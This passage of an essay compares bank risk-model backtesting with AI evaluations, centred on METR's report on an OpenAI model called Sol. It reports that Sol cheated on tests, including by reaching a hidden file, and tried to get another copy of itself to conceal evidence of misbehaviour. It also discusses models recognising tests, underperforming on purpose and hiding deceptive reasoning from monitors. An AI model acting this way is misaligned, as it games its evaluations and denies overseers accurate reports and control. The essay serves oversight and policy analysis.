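| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Someone could quote 11.3 hours to make Sol look safe or 270 hours to make it look powerful. METR avoided such strategic reporting by publishing all three estimates and called none of them robust.

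The Basel backtest resolves a similar ambiguity, between actual and hypothetical losses, by using whichever produces more exceptions. An equally cautious rule would not work well here, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours. Counting every instance of cheating as a failure also has a weakness, at least for judging cyber risk, because finding a way into a hidden file is a skill that an attacker would value.

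METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of agreement.

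### Too few disasters to count

A supervisor can check a bank's VaR against about 250 daily results a year, but no comparable backtest exists for catastrophic harm from AI. Suppose a developer claims its annual risk of causing a catastrophe is 1% when it is really 3%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% at the claimed risk and 74% at the true risk, so a decade without one does little to show which figure is right. Even at 3%, it would take almost a century to have a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe, and that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

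But banking's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Exceptions test the accuracy of VaR on fairly ordinary bad days, and Daníelsson points out that such losses have little bearing on whether a bank will fail. AI developers could run a similar check using small, frequent events, for example by measuring how often attempts to bypass a safeguard succeed. They would face the same problem of inferring the risk of rare disasters from common failures.

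Incident counts also depend on how hard developers look for incidents. A bank cannot lower its number of exceptions by ignoring its profits and losses, but a developer that monitors its models less will record fewer incidents. OpenAI told METR about several incidents, including Sol's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. Regulators who penalised developers for each reported incident might discourage the monitoring that makes the count useful.

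### When the model recognises the test

An AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, unlike a bond portfolio whose VaR is being measured. METR saw substantial signs that Sol could recognise its situation and reason about the test environment. If a model deliberately underperformed in tests, its developer could report the low score in good faith, much as a bank's risk department may calculate VaR correctly from records that a trader has falsified. METR reported cheating that raised Sol's results, but did not report deliberate underperformance.

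A version of Goodhart's problem can arise during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can search the text for signs of deception. If a developer trains a model to stop producing those signs, the model may learn to hide its deception instead of behaving better. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning. It also said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

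### What regulators could borrow from banking

The choice of test date would matter less if testing were continuous or happened at times the developer could not predict. Campos and colleagues recommend repeated tests throughout training and use. The case for unannounced tests is inferred from banks' year-end trimming. A surprise test would stop a developer from preparing for it, but the model might still recognise that it is being tested, so monitoring ordinary use is also necessary.

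Campos and colleagues also call for independent organisations to check test methods and repeat the tests. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report when a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. METR's experience suggests, though this is an inference, that outside testers should also have the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

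The proposal to use several indicators is partly inferred from JPMorgan, where the investment office still breached other risk limits after a new model had halved its VaR. But managers there raised or ignored those limits, so adding indicators does not solve the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant also expect similar effects in systems with several measures. Regulators would need to decide in advance what happens when the indicators disagree, and which counting rule applies.

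The recommendation that penalties should not ease when a developer is under pressure is inferred entirely from banking, where understating risk is most attractive when capital is scarce. Anthropic's current commitments to delay do not apply when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when a delay would hurt the company most. Its argument that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe may be correct. If so, the remedy is a rule that binds every developer, and Anthropic recommends that third parties judge all leading developers' safety arguments. Fines alone might not deter a developer that was running out of money, for the same reason they do not deter a nearly insolvent bank. Restrictions on releasing or using the model would be harder to escape.
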